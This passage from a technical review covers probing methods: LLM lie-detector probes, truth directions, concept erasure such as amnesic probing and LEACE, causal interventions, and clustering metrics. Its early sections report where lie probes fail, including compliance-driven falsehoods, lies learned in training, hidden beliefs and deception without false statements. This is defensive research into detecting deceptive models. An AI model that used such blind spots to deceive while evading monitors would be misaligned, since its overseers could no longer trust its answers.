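Researchers can construct cases in which truth disagrees with likelihood or compliance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three language models answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard, which produced 8,916 answers. The paper defines a lie relative to the assistant's default answer, so the flat-earther's answer counts as a lie even though it suits the character.

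The researchers first tested probes from earlier work on each answer together with the prompt that produced it. Most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But in this data the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a character prompt. Likelihood also correlates with truth, since the honest answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt, where the true answer is less likely than the false one and breaks with the assigned role.

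Three smaller data sets each set one companion against truth:

- For likelihood, the prompt contains a long quiz that awards points for false answers, after which the model finds the false answer more probable every time.
- For belief, the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the model has to answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" as the sum of 7 and 6.

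The table gives the AUROC for truth on Llama 3.3 70B of five earlier types of probe and a new one, described by their training data:

| Training data | Own prompt | Character's prompt | Likelihood opposed | Belief opposed | Compliance opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
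| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes scored worst when compliance opposed truth. All the earlier probes in the table fell below chance, and the lowest score, 0.032, means that the probe nearly always ranked a false answer that followed instructions above a true answer that disobeyed them. The only earlier probe to score above chance in this test is not in the table, and it usually ranked false answers above true ones on ordinary answers (AUROC 0.196). When likelihood opposed truth, only the probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell below chance on this model. This may be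 because the prompt alone can predict the label in such training data.

The new probe in the last row differs from the first mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose correct answer is yes. They trained the probe on both the correct and incorrect answers, labelled by factual accuracy, so the obedient and more likely answer was now labelled false. In a version that used the same topics as the earlier probe, this addition alone raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975 under the character's prompt, and from 0.105 to 1.000 when following the instruction meant answering falsely.

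The perfect scores on the three small data sets were to be expected, because the training data had been built to oppose the same features. The result under the characters' prompts is better evidence, since those questions cover other topics and the answers are whole sentences. The new probe also averaged at least 0.900 on two Gemma models, although it scored only 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3 under the character's prompt. Other features that accompany truth probably still affect the probes. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored 0.99 or higher on all three small data sets but only 0.171 under the characters' prompts, and the researchers have not identified the cause.

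A model's own judgement of its answer also accompanies truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers per question from four language models, using questions about mathematics and about actors in films, and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Lu then asked each model whether its answer was correct and discarded unsure replies. Correctness and self-judgement differ in two of the four resulting groups: right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe for correctness should rank the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse.

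The test probe was the average representation of right answers minus that of wrong ones. Its training never used the model's judgements, but when Lu trained it on mathematics and tested it on films, or the reverse, it tracked the model's judgement in all eight comparisons. Lu also computed a direction for self-judgement with correctness held constant, and a direction for correctness with self-judgement held constant. In every case, transfer was above chance for the self-judgement direction and below chance for the correctness direction.

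These are selected cases, so they don't show how often a model's judgement and the facts conflict in ordinary use. In these cases the probe is of little help in catching mistakes, because it marks as true the same wrong answers that the model accepts. For catching lies, a probe that follows the model's judgement may be more useful. A model that rejects its own correct guess may not contain the relevant knowledge, in which case a probe has none to find.

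### One truth direction or many?

If truth had its own direction in the representation, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had language models answer questions from seven data sets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and trained a linear probe on each to predict whether the answer was correct. The probes transferred between similar collections of factual questions, but generally not between subjects such as trivia and mathematics.

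The probes' weights differed accordingly, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, though it was above 0.7 for two trivia collections with good transfer. Probes restricted to a few entries of the representation mostly used different entries, with an overlap below 15% for most pairs. Calling the probes "orthogonal" still overstates the difference. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, so a value of 0.4 would be a considerable resemblance.

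Bao and colleagues were more optimistic in the same month. They trained probes on simple statements and tested them on negations, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on questions with proposed answers. They attribute the failures on negation more to weak models than to the probes. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated statements in all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded in all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements that probes on the trained model separated perfectly, so the distinction came from the trained model rather than from the probes.

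"Success" in that study meant any AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar. A practical test better shows how strong the transfer is. Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions correctly 55% of the time. Bao and colleagues filtered its answers with a probe trained on statements. The probe classified 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore classified nearly two thirds of the wrong answers as true.

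Differences in the labeled data probably explain part of the disagreement. Bao and colleagues mostly used statements and answers written by other people, many of them plainly true or false. Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers, and a model that gives a wrong answer often does not encode the correct one. A probe for such mistakes may have to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could well differ between arithmetic and trivia.

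In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that both sides are right because general and specific truth directions coexist. They probed Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes barely beat chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies.

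To look for directions specific to one domain, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on several domains and removed its direction from the representations. Probes trained on what was left were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in others. This is good evidence against a single truth direction, since removing it should have left no information about truth. The transfer between the five kinds of statement is equally good evidence against completely separate directions.

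The success of a probe trained on several subjects together is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it seems, because the probe can succeed without one. Suppose that truth shifts the representation along one direction, *a*, in history questions and along a perpendicular direction, *b*, in arithmetic. A probe trained on history would perform at chance on arithmetic. But a probe along *a* + *b* would separate true from false in both subjects, even though they share no truth direction. Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern when a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the plain sum of seven separate probes.

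Ying and colleagues also measured how similar two probes are in a way that ignores directions in which the data hardly vary. For probes with weights *w₁* and *w₂*, and test data with covariance matrix Σ, the similarity is

w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ / √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ · w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)

The correlation between two probes' outputs on the test data predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Much of this close fit follows from how the measure is defined. If the second probe comes from the test domain and is nearly always right there, a first probe that agrees with it must be right too. The measure still shows that a low cosine similarity is poor evidence of separate truth directions, because weights in directions with little variance can lower cosine similarity without affecting any prediction.

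A fairer test of a general direction uses a domain left out of training. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially every time, and neither a more complex probe nor any weighted sum of the other six directions recovered the loss. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of statement and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes reached an AUROC of only 0.62 in the chat model, compared with 0.74 in the base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. Chat training therefore seems to have moved the model's representation of these lies away from that of other falsehoods.

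A probe can rank lies as more truthful than honest answers when the lies are of an unfamiliar kind. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on cases in which Mistral-Small-3.1-24B denied knowing how to do something hazardous. A linear probe trained on other lies had an AUROC of 0.13. A probe trained on half of these cases reached 0.95 on the other half, but it read the representation of a follow-up question, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

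Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that involves no false statement, and Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models can reliably mislead this way. Lies that a model has learned in training are also harder to detect than lies it tells on request. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector based on representations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

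## Does the model use what a probe can decode?

Even without a confound, a probe can succeed on a property that the network's later layers ignore. For example, a network that detects complaints in customers' messages might represent each message with two numbers, *c* for how much it sounds like a complaint and *t* for whether the main verb is in the past tense. If the network outputs 5*c* + 0*t*, a probe can read the tense perfectly from *t*, but changing *t* never changes the output. The probe's score doesn't depend on whether later layers use *t*, because researchers train the probe on the representation alone. Belinkov lists this disconnect between probe and model as one of the main limitations of probing.

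### Properties that the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a chosen property was useless for the task. Tense varies in ordinary training data, so it might help with the decision. For the control version, the researchers kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained a second network on an equally large sample of the ordinary data. They also built one control set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

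They then trained a small nonlinear probe on each network, using separate sentences in which the property varied. Guessing would give 50%. For one of their four types of network, the probes' accuracies were:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

For the other three types, the two accuracies never differed by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Holding the tense constant still made almost no difference.

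The control sets were probably not perfectly constant, because a parser assigned the tenses and its labels matched the standard ones only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to determine whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* start with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* is irrelevant to this task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate in networks with smaller representations, so a network with spare capacity may be more likely to encode irrelevant properties.

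Probe scores may give some information about which properties a model uses. Belinkov's review also cites a study in which models' predictions tended to follow the properties that were easiest to extract, as measured by codelength.

### Removing a property from the representation

If a model uses a property, removing it should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on the language model BERT. They removed properties with iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). The procedure has five steps:

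1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations.
2. Project the representations onto the directions that the probe ignores. For a probe with one weight vector *w*, this replaces *h* with *h* − (*w·h* / *w·w*) *w*.
3. Train a new probe on the result and project again, until no probe beats the most common label by more than one percentage point.
4. Let the model predict words from the final representations and measure its accuracy.
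5. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions.

For example, a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives the representation (2, 1) a sum of 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the sum is 0. A single projection is rarely enough, because several directions may each capture part of the property. If *W₀* to *Wₘ* are the weights of the successive probes, and P_N(W) is the projection onto the directions that *W* ignores, the whole operation is

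P = P_N(Wₘ) … P_N(W₁) P_N(W₀), with *h* replaced by *Ph*

In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%. The results for its last layer were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
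| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can decode but the model does not need. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. This result holds only for the last layer. Accuracy fell somewhat when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers.

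Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties (p = 0.87). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because six properties are very few and raw accuracy ignores the baselines, which range from 11% for grammatical roles to 86% for types of name. Ranking the properties by the probe's gain over the most common label gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. But the drop is also a poor measure of importance, because it ranks the properties in the same order as the number of directions removed. Removing grammatical roles lowered word accuracy by 87 points, only 5 more than removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for this reason.

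### Gentler ways to erase

Removing hundreds of directions destroys much besides the property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection, which removes only the direction between a class's average representation and the average of the rest. *LEACE* (2023) then gave an exact solution for linear probes. Its central theorem is that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average representation. The proof covers all the usual loss functions. The least disruptive way to make the averages equal is

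r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all representations. *W* rescales them so that every direction has the same variance, *P* picks out the directions in which the class averages then differ, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. Removing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT with this formula reduced the number of dimensions by 17. Iterative projection reduced it by 360, and a probe still scored above the baseline.

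Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original experiments with all three methods. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each removal, with the result for random directions in brackets:

| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
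| Iterative projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With iterative projection, random removal lowered scores more than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. The gentler methods do provide such evidence, but their effects are much smaller. Removing grammatical roles lowered the score by 85 points with iterative projection and by 7 with LEACE.

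LEACE also gives better evidence than the six-property comparison that the layers where probes decode a property best may not be the layers where the model uses it most. Erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer of BERT had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas linear probes decode parts of speech best from earlier layers.

### Three objections to removal

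A drop in accuracy may come from features that only correlate with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe can rely on such features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The probe uses the correlated features because they widen the margin between the classes on the hardest training examples.

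Suppose a representation has one number for profession and one for gender, and a classifier of professions uses only the sign of the profession number. The two numbers correlate in the training data, so a probe for gender gives them equal weight. Removing the probe's direction subtracts the average of the two numbers from each. A person at (1, 3) moves to (−1, 1), and a person at (1, −3) moves to (2, −2). They had the same profession, but the classifier now assigns them different ones. Its accuracy falls even though it never used gender, so a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it used gender.

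Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers that they had trained to ignore a concept. They trained one to detect contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words such as "nobody", using examples that all had the same value for negation. They then removed negation by iterative projection. Whenever negation and contradiction correlated in the data used for the removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Stopping the removal early can leave a classifier dependent on a concept it previously ignored. In an artificial task with a correlation of 80%, this had already happened by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop.

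Removing a property can also remove features correlated with it. Removing random directions does not control for this, since it is no more likely to affect the correlated features than any other features. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues give the model back the property's true labels, retrain its output layer and check whether accuracy recovers. But if the property predicts the task well, the labels will restore accuracy even when the removal destroyed something else. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept.

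A more precise eraser reduces the damage to other information but doesn't eliminate it. When LEACE erases gender, it makes the class averages equal on every feature, so it also changes the value for profession if profession and gender correlate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the relation between the representation and a task's labels, but the researcher has to know which task to protect.

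The opposite error is also possible, because a model may still use a property after linear removal. If one class always has the value 0 and the other has 1 or −1 equally often, both averages are 0 and LEACE changes nothing. A later layer can still tell the classes apart by taking the absolute value. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have rebuilt it from nonlinear traces or from the surrounding words. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove nonlinear traces by following the gradients of a neural-network probe, but the LEACE researchers doubt that any method can hide a property from every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the representation.

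*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 after erasure has made the two classes' averages equal. If one class always scores 0, and the other scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

Finally, erasure may put the network into states that it never normally reaches. Moving nouns and verbs to the same average can create a representation halfway between them, which no real word produces. The LEACE paper erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. For Pythia 12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 after random erasure. Random erasure is a weak control, though, because a few random directions carry little of the variance. Predicting each word from its overall frequency alone gives an error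 of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so part of the increase probably comes from later layers receiving input unlike anything in training.

### Pushing along the probe's direction

Researchers can also change a property's value instead of deleting it, and check whether the output changes to match. Suppose a probe uses the direction *w* in a language model's representation *h* to decode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should continue with "are". The researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*w*, where α sets the size and sign of the push towards "singular", and runs the remaining layers. If the model uses this direction for the subject's number, "is" should become more likely. According to earlier work on grammar, summarised by Truong (2026) in *Response-Relevant Information Is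 Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, a good intervention changes one factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and tests a prediction about the direction of the change.

This is a stricter test than removal, since general damage would rarely change the output in the predicted way. A random push of the same length is still a useful comparison. Success shows that the later layers respond to the direction as they would if it stood for the property. The sentiment neuron described earlier passed such a test, because fixing its value made the text positive or negative. It is less certain how much the model normally relies on that neuron. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that questioned its role in prediction, although they consider the results unclear.

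Intervening along a probe's direction can also change the output when the model does not normally use that direction. Suppose a representation has two entries. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but it does not affect the output. The second is always 0 on real text, though changing it would change the output. A probe with weights (1, 1) decodes grammatical number perfectly on real text, because the second entry adds nothing to its score. Subtracting (1, 1) from the plural representation (1, 0) gives (0, −1), which changes the output. The researcher would conclude that the model uses grammatical number, although the output never depends on it on real text.

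If pushing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's output, that result is ambiguous too. The probe may have found the wrong direction, or the model may encode the property elsewhere as well.

### When a causal test passes on any network

A more ambitious test asks whether a network follows a whole algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined such a test on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse. To find it in a network, researchers train an invertible map that turns a layer's representation into a new set of numbers, some of which are meant to hold the variable. They then:

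1. run two sentences through the network and apply the map to both representations;
2. copy the numbers for the variable from the second sentence into the first;
3. reverse the map and let the network finish its computation;
4. check whether the output is the one the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the test's definition does not require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if the maps are unrestricted. The main conditions are that no two inputs produce the same representation and that every output is reachable from every layer.

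The proof relies on the map's flexibility. Since each input has its own representation, the map can identify both sentences exactly. A swap produces a combination of numbers that no real sentence has, so the reverse map can send each combination to a representation that makes the network give the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, just as a flexible probe can learn its task.

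Such maps can be trained in practice. With a nonlinear map, the test reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It also worked, though less perfectly, on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on a fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model's own performance improved during training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so a linear map may itself contribute to the score.

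Some causal tests are still useful despite these results. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained did poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Testing on new names therefore detects at least some maps that have memorised their answers, and the rest can be compared with a random-network baseline.

The other defence is to restrict the map to linear functions, but this assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Researchers have questioned this assumption, and small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly nonlinear representations. But according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where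 there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Without such a reason, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed rule for doing so.

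## Do clustering scores rank embeddings correctly?

Researchers often choose between encoders by embedding the same data with each one, computing a clustering score for each embedding and keeping the encoder with the highest score. This works only if the scores rank the embeddings correctly, though their absolute values can be inaccurate. The ranking can be wrong both for scores that compare clusters with labels and for the silhouette, which measures how well separated the clusters are.

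### Four scores for agreement with labels

Purity treats each cluster as a prediction of its most common class and counts the share of items for which this prediction is right. If *n_kj* is the number of items in cluster *k* that belong to class *j*, and there are *N* items in total,

purity = (1/N) Σ_k max_j n_kj

Several clusters can match the same class. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* warns that such one-way matching may fail when the numbers of clusters and classes differ.

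Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides the mutual information between an item's cluster and its class, *I(C; G)*, by the average of the two entropies, where *H(C)* is the uncertainty about the cluster and *H(G)* the uncertainty about the class:

NMI = I(C; G) / ½[H(C) + H(G)]

Some versions of normalized mutual information (NMI) divide by the smaller of the two entropies, the larger one or their geometric mean. The Python library scikit-learn uses the arithmetic mean by default in *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score*, and its documentation warns that the score is not adjusted for chance.

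The Rand index is the share of item pairs on which a clustering and the labels agree, meaning that both put the two items together or both keep them apart. With many classes, most pairs are apart in both, so almost any reasonable clustering scores close to 1.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) correct for chance in the same way:

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score)

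For AMI, the score is the mutual information and the maximum is usually the average of the two entropies. For ARI, the score is the Rand index and the maximum is 1. The expected score is normally the average over all shuffles of the items that keep the cluster sizes fixed. The adjusted score is 1 for a perfect clustering and averages 0 for random ones.

Suppose there are eight items in two classes of four, and an algorithm puts every item in a cluster of its own. This clustering groups nothing, so it should get the lowest possible score. The four scores are:

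- **Purity is 1**, because the only item in each cluster always belongs to that cluster's most common class.
- **NMI is 0.5.** The cluster determines the class, so the mutual information is equal to *H(G)*, which is 1 bit. *H(C)* is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and 1 divided by the average of 1 and 3 is 0.5.
- **AMI is 0.** However the items are shuffled, each one is still alone in its cluster, so the expected mutual information is also 1 bit, and (1 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.
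- **ARI is 0.** The clustering keeps all 28 pairs apart, which is right for the 16 pairs from different classes. The Rand index is 16/28, or 0.57, and shuffling does not change it.

A comparison with three other clusterings of the same eight items shows how this affects rankings:

| Clustering | Purity | NMI | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of four, each with three items of one class and one of the other | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
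| Two random groups of four (average) | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Four random groups of two (average) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight groups of one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Only the clustering in the first row reflects the classes at all. AMI and ARI are the only scores that rank it first, and NMI ranks it below random pairs.

ARI has a different weakness when class sizes are very unequal. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cells belong to one common type and the rest are split evenly among ten rare types. A clustering that finds the common type but merges all the rare ones has an NMI of 0.74 but an ARI of 0.97, because most pairs of cells involve the common type. *FastAMI* (Klede, Schwinn and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier guideline that ARI suits large classes of equal size and AMI suits unequal classes with some small ones.

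High values are also hard to interpret. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* describes a result with an NMI of 0.96 in which 18 of 100 clusters were in the wrong place. It recommends counting misplaced clusters directly, which is easier to understand but misses errors at the edges of clusters.

### Two biases in NMI

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace NMI's errors to two causes. One is that the usual formula for mutual information leaves out part of the message it describes. Like codelength, mutual information is defined using an imagined message. It is the number of bits a sender saves when transmitting the class labels to a receiver who already knows the clustering. The receiver also needs a table of how many items of each class are in each cluster, but the formula doesn't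 count the bits needed to send it. The table takes few bits when there are a few large clusters, but when every cluster contains a single item, it reveals every label, so the formula omits all the information the sender must transmit.

Without the clustering, the sender needs 1.87 bits for the class sizes of the eight items, in the code that Jerdee and colleagues use, and log₂ 70 = 6.13 bits to pick out one of the 70 ways to divide the items into two classes of four. The total is 8 bits. With the clustering, the table takes 1 bit for each of the eight clusters, and nothing is left to send. The total is again 8 bits, so the clustering saves nothing. The usual formula omits the class sizes and the table, so it gives a saving of 6.13 bits, the largest possible. (The 1 bit per item in the earlier calculation approximates this figure for large data sets.) The *reduced mutual information* counts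 all these bits and is 0 here.

The other bias comes from the normalisation. NMI divides mutual information by a number that depends partly on the clustering being scored, so it can rank two clusterings differently from mutual information alone. For example, splitting the eight items into groups of five and three, with one item misplaced, gives 0.55 bits of mutual information, while putting each item in its own cluster gives 1 bit. After normalisation, the two-group clustering scores higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.50.

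In this example the normalisation happens to correct the order, because splitting the data into more groups raises *H(C)* and so lowers the score. Jerdee and colleagues consider this a fortunate accident, since the same division can also reverse an order that was right. They divide instead by the value for a perfect clustering, which is the same for every candidate:

corrected score = I(C; G) / I(G; G), with *I* as the reduced mutual information

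Correcting only the normalisation makes matters worse, because with ordinary mutual information this formula gives the single-item clusters a perfect score of 1. In ordinary NMI the two biases partly cancel. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* (2024) shows mathematically that a bias remains, and that it is strongest when an algorithm finds more groups than the labels contain.

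To see whether this matters in practice, Jerdee and colleagues tested algorithms that look for communities, groups of closely connected points in a network. They generated artificial networks of 200 to 51,200 points with known communities and compared the three best algorithms using six versions of mutual information. InfoMap scored best under all six versions on large networks with clear communities. On smaller or less clearly divided networks, modularity maximisation did better, but which of its two settings came first depended on the score. NMI mostly ranked the setting that looks for small communities higher, while the corrected score ranked the standard setting higher.

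The number of communities explains the disagreement. On networks of 3,200 points, the standard setting found somewhat too few communities, while the setting for small communities found far too many. NMI gave that second setting a positive score on networks whose communities were too faint for any algorithm to detect. AMI and the reduced score gave similar results, although AMI was somewhat too high on the faintest communities. These experiments used networks, but the scores depend only on the two sets of labels, so the same biases apply to clusters of embeddings.

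### Chance depends on the random model

To adjust for chance, AMI and ARI need a definition of a random clustering. One option is to shuffle items among clusters of fixed sizes. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) also considers drawing from all clusterings with the same number of clusters, or from all possible clusterings. With either of these, the reference labels can stay fixed while the clustering varies, which makes sense when the labels are given.

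In the eight-item example, the clustering with six items in the right group and the one with eight single-item clusters both have a Rand index of 0.57. Their ARIs are 0.13 and 0 with shuffling, 0.14 and 0 if the number of clusters is fixed but their sizes can vary, and 0.07 for both if every possible clustering is equally likely. Under this last model, all clusterings of the same items have the same expected score, so the adjustment keeps any ranking errors of the plain Rand index.

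Gates and Ahn recommend a model that fixes whatever the clustering method fixes. K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *K* centres, fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes. When they ran it 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, the cluster sizes varied widely between runs. The usual ARI was consistently higher than a version that fixes only the number of clusters, and most runs ranked differently under the two versions.

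The choice of chance baseline can decide whether a method seems to work at all. In 35 studies of gene activity in cancer, Gates and Ahn compared clusters of tissue samples with the known labels. In seven studies, the clusters were better than chance by the usual ARI but worse than chance when the baseline fixed only the number of clusters. Some of the seven had a usual ARI above 0.4. Three other studies showed the reverse.

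These reversals do not show that the usual ARI was wrong in all seven studies. Most ways of dividing many items into a fixed number of groups produce groups of similar size, whereas real algorithms often produce one large group and several tiny ones. Gates and Ahn acknowledge that other distributions may describe real clusterings better. A ranking of embeddings is therefore more convincing if it holds under several random models.

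An adjusted score can also be unfair when a researcher picks the best of many clusterings. A random division of the eight items into two groups of four has an AMI of −0.13, 0.08 or 1, while single-item clusters always score exactly 0. Both average 0, but only the groups of four can reach a high score by luck. Klede and colleagues describe a remedy, the standardised mutual information, which divides the excess over chance by its standard deviation:

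SMI = (I − expected I) / (standard deviation of I)

It is slow to compute, and even AMI can take too long on large data sets with many small clusters, so many researchers use plain NMI. Klede and colleagues offer a faster method that estimates the expected value from random samples.

### The silhouette with labels in place of clusters

To compute the silhouette of a point, let *a* be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* the average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is then

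s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a clustering is the average over all points. Peter Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette in 1987 to evaluate the output of clustering algorithms, and researchers use it to choose the number of clusters within one embedding. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, illustrate this with simulated points in three groups. Dividing the points into two, three and four clusters with k-means gave average silhouettes of 0.72, 0.78 and 0.62, so the right number scored highest. Such a choice does not always work, as a later section explains, but at least the points and the distances between them are the same in every comparison.

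Single-cell biologists use the silhouette differently, replacing the clusters in the formula with external labels such as cell types. They often combine measurements from several laboratories, donors or instruments, which differ because of batch effects. An integration method computes an embedding that is supposed to remove these effects and preserve the biological differences. Researchers evaluate integration methods by comparing the silhouette scores of their embeddings.

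Multiplying all distances by ten leaves the silhouette unchanged, but changing the shape of a group does not. Suppose one embedding represents only the type of each cell, and a typical cell has a mean distance of *a* = 2 to cells of its own type and *b* = 10 to cells of the nearest other type, which gives a silhouette of 0.8. A second embedding also represents how active each cell is, which spreads out every type along a new direction. Now *a* is about 6, *b* is about 11.5 and the silhouette is about 0.48. The second embedding scores lower even though it contains more biology and the types are just as far apart.

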